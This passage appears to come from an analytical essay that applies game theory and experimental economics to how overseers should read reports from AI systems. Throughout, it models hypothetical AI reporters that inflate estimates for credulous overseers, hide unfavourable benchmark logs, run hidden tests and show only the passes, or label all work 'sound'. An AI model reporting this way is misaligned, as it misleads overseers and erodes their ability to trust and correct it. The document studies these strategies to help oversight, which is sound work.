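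With a scale of 10 hours, a bias of half an hour and α = 0.5, the agent adds one hour to every true figure up to 8.8 and reports 10 for anything higher. A sophisticated overseer who reads "10" knows only that the true figure is between 8.8 and 10, so she chooses 9.4. The top range forms a single pool like this whenever α is above 1/4, but splits into several pools, all with reports close to 10, when α is lower.

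The end of the scale limits a credulous overseer's error, but the report can still harm her. When α is 0.5, a calculation from their formulas shows that it does so once b exceeds about 16 per cent of the scale.

The next table shows the average losses, calculated on the 10-hour scale with b = 0.5. The average loss without a report is 8.33. The last row shows Crawford and Sobel's most informative equilibrium, which has three intervals.

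| α | Inflation below the pool | States revealed exactly | Credulous loss | Sophisticated loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 9.5 | 0.24 | – | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 8.8 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 to 8 | 3.47 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 0 | – | none | – | 1.59 | 1.59 |

An overseer loses 0.24 if the reporter knows she is credulous and 1.59 if it knows she is sophisticated. Ottaviani and Squintani prove this ordering by comparing the first case to delegation. The credulous overseer in effect lets the reporter set its own hours, up to a maximum of 10, so she puts up with its bias but benefits from everything it knows. The ordering holds only if the bias is modest. Once the bias b is above about a third of the scale, the credulous overseer does worse than she would with no report, whereas a sophisticated one never does.

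### Teaching overseers or reducing the bias

Suppose a training course turns half of the credulous overseers into sophisticated ones, so that α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The loss for each newly sophisticated overseer falls from 0.94 to 0.07. The loss for each overseer who remains credulous rises from 0.94 to 3.47, because the agent now adds two hours instead of one. Overseers who were already sophisticated also lose a little, because the pool at the top widens from 1.2 hours to 2. The average loss nearly doubles, from 0.48 to 0.92. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating credulous receivers can reduce the information that the sender transmits.

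Reducing the bias has no such side effect. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while α stays at 0.5, the agent reveals every state up to 9.4 and the average loss drops to 0.12. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore suggest cutting the links between experts and interest groups, for example by setting up independent bodies of experts.

Kartik and colleagues make a similar case for "Chinese walls", which separate a bank's research from its investment banking. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a bank would want to set up such a wall itself, because its bias only makes its research less believable. When some investors are credulous, the bank can gain by misleading them, so regulators may have to require the wall. The corresponding step for the agent in the example would be to stop rewarding it for long runs.

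The education effect depends on how the reporter responds. An *adaptive* reporter chooses its reports based on how the overseer actually reads them. A deployed model that is not retrained and does not adjust to its readers may keep adding one hour whatever the overseers have learned. The same course would then cut the average loss from 0.48 to about 0.25 and leave nobody worse off. The harm would come only when the developer trained a new version against the better-informed overseers. Even with an adaptive reporter, each overseer gains by learning how to read the reports, and the harm falls mostly on those the course does not reach.

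### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the reporter knows α. Kartik and colleagues point out that no overseer has to be credulous, as long as the reporter believes one could be. The α in the formula is therefore the reporter's estimate of the share of overseers who are credulous. A reporter that thinks one overseer in ten is credulous will inflate its report by 10b, even if half of them are.

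Kartik and colleagues also allow for partly credulous receivers, who suspect exaggeration and lower the reported figure by some rule of their own. If the reporter knows the rule, it can raise its report until the lowered figure is x + b/α again. An overseer who takes an hour off every estimate therefore gets no lasting protection from a reporter that adapts.

Sophisticated overseers also need to know the bias. An overseer who is wrong about b by e is wrong about the inflation by e/α, which is ten times as large when α is 0.1. She may also be unsure whether the reporter is biased at all. Ottaviani and Squintani compare their model with one by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which every receiver is rational but does not know whether the sender is biased. Receivers again learn low states exactly and high states only roughly, but their actions are right on average.

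The equilibrium with x + b/α may not be the only one. Ottaviani and Squintani show that Crawford and Sobel's intervals can still form an equilibrium when α is small enough. For each interval, the reporter then names the action a sophisticated overseer would choose, so a credulous overseer does just as well, and the loss of 4 at α = 0.1 is not inevitable. But this equilibrium requires sophisticated overseers who see an unexpectedly high number to conclude that the right action is lower than they would otherwise have thought. Ottaviani and Squintani find this inference somewhat implausible. Their own equilibrium on the unlimited scale avoids the problem because the reporter uses every possible number.

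An overseer can take a report literally only if it has a literal meaning. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, shows that in a game where messages don't directly affect payoffs, swapping their labels turns any equilibrium into another one, so the theory alone doesn't fix what words mean. Credulous readers supply the meaning themselves. A number of hours is clear enough, but two credulous overseers could draw quite different conclusions from "this should run fine for a while".

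Sobel also distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. A message deceives if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. By these definitions, every report of x + b/α is a lie, but on the unlimited scale it does not deceive the sophisticated overseers, who learn the exact truth.

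An exaggerated report doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a fully rational receiver and a sender who has some reason not to misreport, perhaps the risk of an audit or the effort of falsifying records. The sender still almost always exaggerates, because the receiver expects it and would infer too low a value from the true figure.

### Evidence from the laboratory

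Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in an experiment they first described in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003). A sender saw a number s, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message from the same set. The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9 and earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points. The sender's points followed the same formula with s + d in place of s, where the bias d was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4.

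According to the theory, no information can pass when d = 4. The receiver should choose 5 whatever the message and earn an average of 71.59 points, the same as she could earn with no message.

Cai and Wang found that messages carried less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still carried some at d = 4. After the message "5", for example, the true number averaged 3.25, whereas it would have averaged 5 if the message had carried no information. Receivers also relied on the messages more than the theory allows. Senders exaggerated heavily. Ottaviani and Squintani report that, when the bias was large, senders chose the highest message, 9, 57 per cent of the time. A receiver who took "9" literally would average only 29 points if senders used it equally often in every state.

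Despite this trust, the receivers' average earnings were very close to the theoretical prediction, so at d = 4 they did about as well as they would have without messages. Cai and Wang attribute this to the mix of types among their subjects, about three quarters of whom they could classify. Some senders told the truth while others named the action they wanted, and some receivers believed the message while others subtracted the bias. The experimenters paired people at random, so gains from some pairings offset losses from others. Overseers who all face the same exaggerating AI system would not benefit from honest senders.

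Changing the payoffs, changing the available messages, or giving senders only a noisy signal of the number made little difference. Cai and Wang also found no clear sign of learning in a 31-round session. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar over-communication among Taiwanese subjects.

Ottaviani and Squintani count these results in favour of their model. It predicts inflated messages that carry more information than the fully rational theory allows, with the least information at the top of the scale. Cai and Wang's data show all of this. The match is incomplete, though, because the experiment had some honest senders and the model has none. Some of that honesty may have been strategic. *Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling in its experiment coincided with the best response to the subjects'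 beliefs.

It is also doubtful that senders settle on a stable amount of inflation. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private preferences competed to influence one receiver, and their exaggeration grew over time. That looks more like the climb from b towards b/α than its end point, although the game was different. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* raises the possibility that both the exaggeration and the over-communication are artefacts of the laboratory, including how subjects have to phrase their messages.

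### Small investors and analysts' recommendations

Stock recommendations provide evidence from outside the laboratory, with real money at stake. Analysts advise investors to buy, hold or sell particular shares, and they have reasons to lean towards "buy". Any investor can act on a "buy", while a "sell" mostly concerns people who already own the shares, so a "buy" brings the analyst's firm more commissions. Favourable ratings also keep the company's managers willing to talk to the analyst. The pressure is strongest on affiliated analysts, whose firm belongs to an investment bank that is handling a share or bond issue for the company.

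Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, examined whether investors allow for analysts' incentives. As their 2004 working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, describes, they matched recommendations to trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, used trade size to tell individuals from institutions, and looked for unusual buying or selling after each recommendation. Only 4.5 per cent of the recommendations were negative, and those from affiliated analysts leaned even further towards "buy".

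Large traders treated the recommendations as inflated. They did not react unusually to "buy", and they sold after "hold". Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after "buy" and doing nothing unusual after "hold". Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more when they came from affiliated analysts, while small traders made no distinction.

The working paper reports that the small investors, who took the recommendations literally, earned negative abnormal returns from their trading, meaning that they did worse than a benchmark for ordinary market performance. This suggests that the advice harmed those who followed it, although the benchmark is not quite a no-report baseline, since nobody knows what these investors would have bought without the advice. Recommendations from unaffiliated analysts did better than those from affiliated ones over every period from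 three months to five years.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that difficulty finding out which analysts were affiliated does not explain small investors' behaviour. An investor who knew about the bias but not the affiliations would still discount all recommendations by the average amount, and small investors did not. Some analysts were also easy to recognise as independent because their firms never handled share or bond issues. Their recommendations had the least upward bias, but small investors showed no unusual response to them. Inattention is also a poor explanation, because people who react strongly to recommendations have a chance to notice how rarely analysts recommend selling.

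These results show that small investors read too literally, but they do not show that analysts chose the amount of exaggeration with those readers in mind, as the model assumes. Analysts may also choose to cover companies they already like, which would make their recommendations too positive without any intent to mislead. A literal reader would lose money either way. In a later paper, *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (2009), Malmendier and Shanthikumar set out to separate strategic exaggeration, meant to trigger purchases by small investors and please management, from the non-strategic kind.

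Competition between analysts did not protect the credulous investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that the more analysts covered a stock, the more the affiliated ones distorted their recommendations upwards.

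## Overseers who know of the bias but misjudge it

An overseer who knows that an AI system exaggerates still has to decide how much to subtract from its reports. In the model with credulous overseers, the reporter sends x + b/α, where b is its bias and α is the probability it assigns to facing a credulous overseer. Suppose an overseer knows α but estimates the bias as b̂, so she subtracts b̂/α from every report. The consequences are calculated from the model's formulas, not observed in real overseers.

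### Subtracting the wrong amount

Her error depends on whether the reporter adapts to her.

1. A reporter that doesn't adapt keeps sending x + b/α, perhaps because its other overseers read it correctly or because nobody retrains it. She chooses x + b/α − b̂/α, so her error is (b − b̂)/α.
2. An adaptive reporter knows that every overseer who isn't credulous subtracts b̂/α. By the same first-order condition as before, its best report is now x + b + (1 − α)b̂/α. She takes off b̂/α, which leaves x + b − b̂. Her error is b − b̂.

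Her loss is the square of her error. Without a report, her expected loss is s², where s is the standard deviation of x. A reporter that doesn't adapt therefore leaves her worse off than no report when b̂ is wrong by more than αs, while an adaptive one does so only when b̂ is wrong by more than s. The table uses b = 0.2, α = 0.1 and s = 1, so the expected loss without a report is 1.

| Her estimate b̂ | Amount she subtracts | Her loss, reporter doesn't adapt | Her loss, adaptive reporter | Credulous overseer's loss, adaptive reporter |
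|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 8.41 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 14.44 |

An overseer who misjudges the bias does better when the reporter adapts. The reporter does best when she chooses x + b, so if she subtracts too much, it inflates its report further. This makes the credulous overseers' errors larger, because they take the higher figure literally. If the reporter were certain that it faced her, it could get her to choose exactly x + b, and her error would be b no matter how much she subtracted.

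Overestimating the bias harms the overseer as much as underestimating it by the same amount. In the deploy-or-hold example, an overseer who overestimated the bias just held the work, as she would have done without a report, but here she shifts every estimate by a fixed amount. Suppose an agent's jobs take 5 hours on average, and it reports 7.5 hours for one that will take 5.5. With b̂ = 0.3, she subtracts 3 and plans for 4.5 hours. She therefore waits less than the average 5 hours, although the report, read correctly, is a reason to wait longer.

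By contrast, an overseer who reads the report correctly but only half trusts it would move halfway from 5 to 5.5. If she discounts every report by moving only a fraction λ of the way from the mean to the correct figure, her expected loss is (1 − λ)²s², which is never more than s².

Getting the direction of the bias wrong is worse than ignoring it. An overseer who thinks the agent understates by the same amount, so that b̂ = −0.2, adds 2 hours to a figure that is already 2 hours too high. If the reporter doesn't adapt, her loss is 16, four times that of a credulous overseer. An overseer who knows the bias exactly can still misjudge α. If she thinks α is 0.2 when it is 0.1, she subtracts 1 hour instead of 2, as she would if she had estimated the bias at half its true size.

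### Telling the overseer about the bias

The obvious remedy is to tell the overseer what the reporter's interests are. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out that policies on conflicts of interest vary widely but almost always include disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full design. Some of the 147 students in the experiment were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned up to $5 for accuracy. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read. In one of the three groups, advisers also earned more when estimators were accurate. In the other two, they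 earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these two groups, a line in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

| Average in dollars | Shared interest in accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | 0.82 | 3.32 | 7.10 |
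| Distance between suggestion and estimator's guess | 3.61 | 5.17 | 7.64 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Estimator's absolute error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' own estimates grew by only about $2.50, a change that was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew significantly, and the fall in their earnings just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

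Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice further because they expect estimators to discount it. The model predicts this too, because inflation rises when fewer readers are credulous. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The model doesn't include this, and it may have no counterpart in an AI system. Strategic exaggeration requires only a reporter that adapts and gains from moving the overseer's estimate.

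The estimators' side of the result is harder to interpret. The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses varied widely. People tended to undervalue the jars, even when advisers had no reason to mislead. Inflated advice was therefore often closer to the truth than honest advice, and Cain concedes that discounting often moved estimators in the wrong direction. When the experimenters measured errors against the average private estimate of advisers with no conflict of interest, disclosure still raised the error, from $4.52 to $6.20. The experiment shows that disclosure made the advice less useful, but it had no group without advice, so it doesn't show that the advice was worse than none.

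A follow-up avoided the problem with the jars by using four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, conflicted advisers suggested $236,000, and those who also had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined strategic exaggeration and moral licensing in further studies and again found that disclosure can backfire.

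People may also correct too little because a number affects them even when they know they should distrust it. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students were told that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high or too low, and others that it was random. The students' answers shifted towards the figures they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference.

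Later experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some of them suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce disclosure's perverse effects. Cain and Banker doubt that the favourable results carry over to places like a doctor's office. They think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, describes a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen the conflict and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

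### When disclosure hurts an overseer who reasons correctly

Disclosing an expert's bias can do harm even if nobody misreads the disclosure. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared advice from an expert whose bias everyone knows with advice from one whose bias stays private. In many of their cases, both the expert and the decision-maker did better when the bias stayed private.

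An example in which the direction of bias is initially unknown shows how this can happen. Let x be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the reporter's bias be +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability. If the overseer learns the direction, and the reporter knows she has learned it, the reporter can convey nothing, because in Crawford and Sobel's model a known bias of 1/4 is just large enough to prevent any communication. The overseer's expected loss is then 0.083, the same as without a report.

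If the direction of the bias stays private, there is an equilibrium with two reports, "low" and "high". A reporter with an upward bias sends "high" when x is above 1/4, and one with a downward bias sends it when x is above 3/4. The overseer can't tell which type she faces, so she chooses the average x over both types given the report, which is 11/16 after "high" and 5/16 after "low". These actions are equally far from 1/2, so each reporter does best by following its own cut-off. The overseer's expected loss is 0.048, and the reporter's falls from 0.146 to 0.064.

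The harm comes from the reporter's response to the disclosure. If the overseer discovered the direction without the reporter's knowledge, the reporter would keep its cut-offs and her loss would fall further, to 0.036. But if she became sure of the wrong direction, her loss would be 0.099, which is worse than having no report.

In an earlier model, Li's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* found that disclosing the bias never benefits either side when the decision-maker doesn't know its direction. The decision-maker does best when the two directions are about equally likely. Li and Liu (2022), later summarizing Li and Madarász's result in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, add the condition that the bias is not too large. Keeping the bias private also protects only an overseer who knows that both directions are possible, not one who assumes there is no bias.

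### What silence means

A reporter can mislead an overseer just by leaving things out. Suppose an agent has run a benchmark on its work, and any score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. It can attach the log or leave it out but can't forge it, and it wants the overseer's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

If the overseer guessed 5 whenever the log was missing, any agent with a score above 5 would attach it. A missing log would then mean a score between 0 and 5, so she should guess 2.5. Agents with scores above 2.5 would then attach their logs too, and she would have to lower her guess again. This continues until only an agent with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by attaching the log. Economists call this unravelling. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, traces it to work by Milgrom, Grossman and Hart in 1980 and 1981.

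An agent with a poor score reveals it only if silence would look worse, so the argument depends on what the overseer infers from silence. It also assumes that she knows the agent has a score. If the agent has one only with probability r, she should guess y after silence, where (1 − r)(5 − y) = ry²/20. The left side is how far y falls below 5 when there is no score, and the right side is how far y exceeds the scores the agent hides, each weighted by its probability. The solution is y = 4.1 when r = 0.5 and y = 2.4 when r = 0.9. Rappoport proves more generally that the sender always does better if the receiver believes it has less evidence. An overseer who doesn't realise how much an AI system records about its own work will therefore be too lenient when the system leaves something out.

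Reading silence too leniently cannot by itself leave the overseer worse off than if the agent could never report. Suppose r is 0.9 but she thinks it is 0.5, so she guesses 4.1 after silence. The agent then hides every score below 4.1, and the correct guess is 2.7. She learns less from the silence than she could, but her belief lies on the segment between her prior and the correct belief, so the segment argument applies. She is also no worse off if she ignores silence and guesses 5.

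A laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found this kind of leniency. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports that receivers in the experiment were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, and that senders responded by hiding unfavourable evidence.

An agent's silence becomes dangerous when the overseer takes it as good news. Many monitoring arrangements ask an agent to flag problems and treat the absence of a flag as permission to go ahead. In the deploy-or-hold example, an overseer who trusts silence loses 0.36 if the agent stays silent about four in five flawed jobs, the same as if a reporter had labeled those jobs "sound".

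An overseer who knows the direction of an expert's bias is more suspicious of silence, and this can hurt her, even if she is rational, when the expert had nothing to report. In a paper still marked preliminary, Li and Liu study an expert who may not know the state and can't lie about it. They find that disclosing the direction of a small bias hurts the decision-maker when the expert is unlikely to be informed. For example, suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the bias is 0.2 in either direction, and the expert is informed half the time. By their formulas, disclosing an upward bias moves the decision-maker's choice after silence from 0.50 to 0.42 and raises her expected loss from 0.052 to 0.056. If the expert always knows the state, disclosure helps her.

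### True statements from a selective reporter

An overseer can be right to believe every statement in a report and still have the wrong model of the reporter. Suppose an agent tests its own work in the deploy-or-hold example. Each test passes with probability 0.9 if the work is sound and 0.3 if it is flawed. The agent runs N tests and shows the overseer the log of one that passed, if any did. The log is genuine, but she assumes the agent ran no other tests. Her belief that the work is sound rises to 0.82, so she deploys.

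| Tests run (N) | Chance that flawed work yields a pass to show | Correct belief after the pass | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.61 | −0.57 |

A second hidden test is enough to lower her payoff below the baseline of 0. With ten tests, she does almost as badly as if she deployed everything. With two or more tests, her threshold of 0.75 lies between her belief and the correct one. If the threshold were 0.85, she would not deploy after a single pass, and the hidden tests would not lower her payoff.

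The share of honest reporters also affects how much a biased reporter inflates. *Strategic Argumentation* models a biased expert who chooses which arguments to present, and finds that he inflates his reports more when the decision-maker expects him to be honest. In the numerical model, by contrast, the reporter inflates less when a larger share of overseers is credulous.

Farina and colleagues tested how people read selected evidence, in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A sender saw the colour of an urn, which was red or yellow with equal probability, and drew N balls from it. Each ball had a letter from A to D, and 45 per cent of the balls in the red urn were A's, compared with 10 per cent in the yellow urn. The sender could show up to K of the drawn balls to a receiver, who then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher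 guesses, and receivers earned more for more accurate ones. K was 1 or 3, N was K, 10 or 50, and everyone knew both numbers.

When senders could show every ball they drew, they hid about a third of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed and mostly picked the best ones. Receivers partly accounted for this selection. With K = 1, their average guess after seeing an A fell from 0.82 when the sender had drawn one ball to 0.64 when the sender had drawn fifty. If all senders showed their best ball, the correct guess after fifty draws would be about 0.50, because fifty draws from a yellow urn almost always include an A. The correct guess was somewhat higher in the experiment because a minority of senders held back good balls when the urn was yellow.

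Receivers guessed about 10 to 15 percentage points too high when a sender with no room for selection showed nothing. They guessed too high by a similar amount after seeing selected balls in three of the four treatments with selection, and by about 5 points in the fourth. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common. Farina and colleagues find that the pattern fits a population in which some receivers are naive, meaning that they apply Bayes' rule but take the balls they see at face value and infer nothing from missing ones.

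In the treatment with K = 3 and N = 50, the messages left receivers worse off than no messages would have, by a calculation from the paper's figures. Guesses were 12.1 points too high on average and had a correlation of only 0.15 with the colour of the urn. If v is the standard deviation of the guesses, their mean squared error is 0.25 + v² − 0.15v + 0.121², which has a minimum of 0.259 at v = 0.075. A receiver who ignored every message and always guessed one half would have had an error of 0.25. For the other treatments, the figures don't show that the error exceeds 0.25 for every value of v.

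Requiring senders to show all K balls would change little when N is large, because they nearly always do so already. When senders had fifty balls to choose from, receivers' guesses tracked the colour no better with three balls than with one, although in theory receivers learn more from three.

These receivers at least knew how many balls the sender had drawn, whereas an overseer may not know how many tests an AI system ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who can run extra experiments in private and choose which results to show. If the receiver knows the maximum number of experiments, the sender can prove that it has hidden nothing by running that many uninformative experiments and showing all the results. If she doesn't know the maximum, even a complete set of results may look selective to her, and a sender who would gain from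 hiding results can lose credibility without hiding any.

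## Whether experience corrects the wrong model

An overseer can compare an AI system's reports with what happened afterwards. This later observation of the true state, or *outcome feedback*, can teach her the system's true reporting strategy only if her model gives that strategy some probability. If her model is misspecified and gives it none, she will come to believe something else, which depends on the outcomes she sees.

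### Where beliefs settle when every candidate is wrong

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian whose candidate models are all wrong ends up believing the ones closest to the data. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If an observation y has true probability Q(y), and candidate θ gives it probability Q_θ(y), the divergence of θ is

K(θ) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y) ÷ Q_θ(y)], with the sum running over all observations y.

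The divergence K(θ) is zero if candidate θ gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch why it determines which candidate the odds come to favor. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. After t observations, the odds on θ₁ against θ₂ have changed by a factor of about exp(−t[K(θ₁) − K(θ₂)]). The odds therefore eventually favor the candidate with the smaller divergence, however small the difference and whatever the starting odds.

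Suppose that in the deploy-or-hold example, where 60 per cent of the work is sound, the reporter labels everything "sound". The overseer believes that the reporter is honest but makes mistakes at the same rate, e, on sound and flawed work. No value of e is right, because this reporter mislabels all of the flawed work and none of the sound work. If she deploys every job, she finds that four labels in ten were wrong, so e = 0.4 fits best. If she starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of e = 0.1 over e = 0.4, then after 30 typical jobs the odds are about 115 to 1 in favour of e = 0.4.

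At e = 0.4, her belief after a "sound" report is 0.69, which is below her threshold of 0.75, so she stops deploying and sees different data from then on.

### When the overseer's decisions shape the evidence

Esponda and Pouzo extend Berk's result to learners whose own actions affect what they observe. They define a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* as a strategy for each player, supported by a belief that meets two conditions:

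1. The strategy is the best one given the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to the candidates with the lowest divergence from what the player observes, where each action counts in proportion to how often the strategy takes it.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one.

The calculation below, which is not from their paper, finds the equilibrium for the overseer and the reporter that always writes "sound". Their framework assumes that players know how often each of their own signals arrives, so the calculation treats the report as part of what the overseer observes after choosing whether to deploy.

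1. When she deploys, she sees the label and the true state. In her model, the label "sound" appears on sound work with probability 0.6(1 − e) and on flawed work with probability 0.4e. These data fit e = 0.4 best.
2. When she holds, she sees only the label. In her model, "sound" has probability 0.6(1 − e) + 0.4e, or 0.6 − 0.2e. Since the label is "sound" every time, these data fit e = 0 best.
3. Her belief after "sound" is 0.6(1 − e) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2e), which equals her threshold of 0.75 when e = 1/3. She deploys if her estimate is lower and holds if it is higher.
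4. If she deploys a share d of the jobs, the best-fitting e satisfies d = e(1 − e) ÷ (1.2 − 2.4e). At e = 1/3, this gives d = 5/9.

| Share of jobs deployed | Best-fitting e | Belief after "sound" | Better action at that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Deploy |
| 1/4 | 0.22 | 0.84 | Deploy |
| 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.76 | Deploy |
| 5/9 | 0.33 | 0.75 | Either |
| 3/4 | 0.37 | 0.72 | Hold |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | Hold |

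She cannot settle on always deploying or always holding, because each policy produces evidence that favors the other. She deploys until the flawed jobs raise her estimate above 1/3, then holds until a run of "sound" labels brings it down again. In the long run she deploys 5/9 of the jobs. Each deployment loses 0.6 on average, so she loses an average of 1/3 per job indefinitely, while an overseer with no reports would hold everything and lose nothing.

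Her behaviour does settle down in this way, at least if she considers only finitely many error rates. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, prove that when a short-sighted Bayesian has only two actions, the share of the time she takes each one converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They assume away certain coincidences among her candidate models, such as two fitting equally well. With three or more actions, the shares may never converge.

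Experience does limit the damage. When the loss from flawed work is 3, a credulous overseer who never learned would deploy everything and lose 0.6 per job. If the loss from flawed work rises to 9, she would lose 3 per job, while the overseer who estimates e would deploy only one job in seven and lose 0.43 per job. By the same formulas, the overseer who estimates e loses less than 0.5 per job however large the loss from flawed work is.

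She also has plenty of evidence that something is wrong. With e at 1/3, she should expect the label "sound" on 53 per cent of jobs, but she sees it on all of them. She should expect three quarters of her deployments to go well, but only 60 per cent do. A real engineer would probably notice that the system never reports a flaw, but a Bayesian who considers only values of e has to attribute both discrepancies to chance. She could learn that deploying isn't worthwhile just by keeping a running total of her gains and losses, and some learning rules with guarantees use such records instead of a model of the reporter.

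Seeing every outcome doesn't always correct a wrong model either. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, so a poor one is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. The instructor doesn't allow for this, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and she becomes surer as she sees more students. In the same way, an engineer who rewrites an agent's instructions after each bad report could come to believe that her rewrites help.

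Cursedness can also survive unlimited feedback. Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who sees both the seller's asking price and the true value after each round, but assumes the two are unrelated. He learns how often each price and each value occurs, but never learns that they are related. Similarly, an overseer might keep one tally of how often the system writes "sound" and another of how often its work is sound, without comparing them job by job. She would end up fully cursed and ignore the labels, which leaves her at the baseline.

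### Why suspicion can outlast trust

Experience corrects too much trust if the overseer's model allows for lying and flaws show after deployment. Suppose the reporter labels flawed work "sound" with probability q = 0.8. The overseer knows that q could have any value but expects it to be low, as if she had already seen one false label in ten flawed jobs. She deploys work labeled "sound" until her estimate of q passes 0.5. On average, this takes about 13 more flawed jobs, or 33 jobs in all, and she loses about 12. After that she holds the work and loses nothing more.

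This protection fails when flaws stay hidden. Suppose the reporter labels everything "sound", only one flaw in ten is discovered, and the overseer counts every deployment without a discovered flaw as a success. She loses an average of 0.6 per job but records an average gain of 0.84.

Too much suspicion can last even when the reporter is perfectly honest. An overseer might think the labels are random, with "sound" coming up 60 per cent of the time whatever the state of the work. Her belief that a job is sound then stays at 0.6 whatever the label, so she holds every job. An honest reporter also writes "sound" on 60 per cent of jobs, so nothing she sees contradicts her view. Her payoff stays at the baseline of 0, and she misses a gain of 0.6 per job.

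*Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) studies this kind of suspicion. It calls an action *revealing* if its payoff depends on the state and *non-revealing* otherwise. Whoever takes a revealing action can work out the state from the payoff. Deploying is revealing and holding is non-revealing. In the model, a sender publicly commits to a reporting strategy, and a series of receivers use it to interpret the sender's signals. The receivers also consider an alternative, in which the signals are equally frequent but carry no information. They compare the alternative with the announced strategy using the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the whole history under the alternative divided by its probability under the announced strategy. If the factor exceeds a threshold α, they switch to the alternative, and they switch back only if the evidence becomes equally strong in the other direction.

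If every action is revealing, the receivers almost surely end up believing the announced strategy, which is the true one. In Ko's main example, only one of the two actions, buying, is revealing. A product is good with probability 0.3, and buying it yields 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. A test passes all good products and 3/7 of bad ones, which is the best test for the seller if buyers trust it. Half of the products they buy are then bad. Each bad purchase multiplies the Bayes factor by 1.4, and each good one multiplies it by 0.6. If an unlucky run pushes the factor above α, the buyers stop buying. From then on they see only test results, which are equally likely under both views, so they never start buying again.

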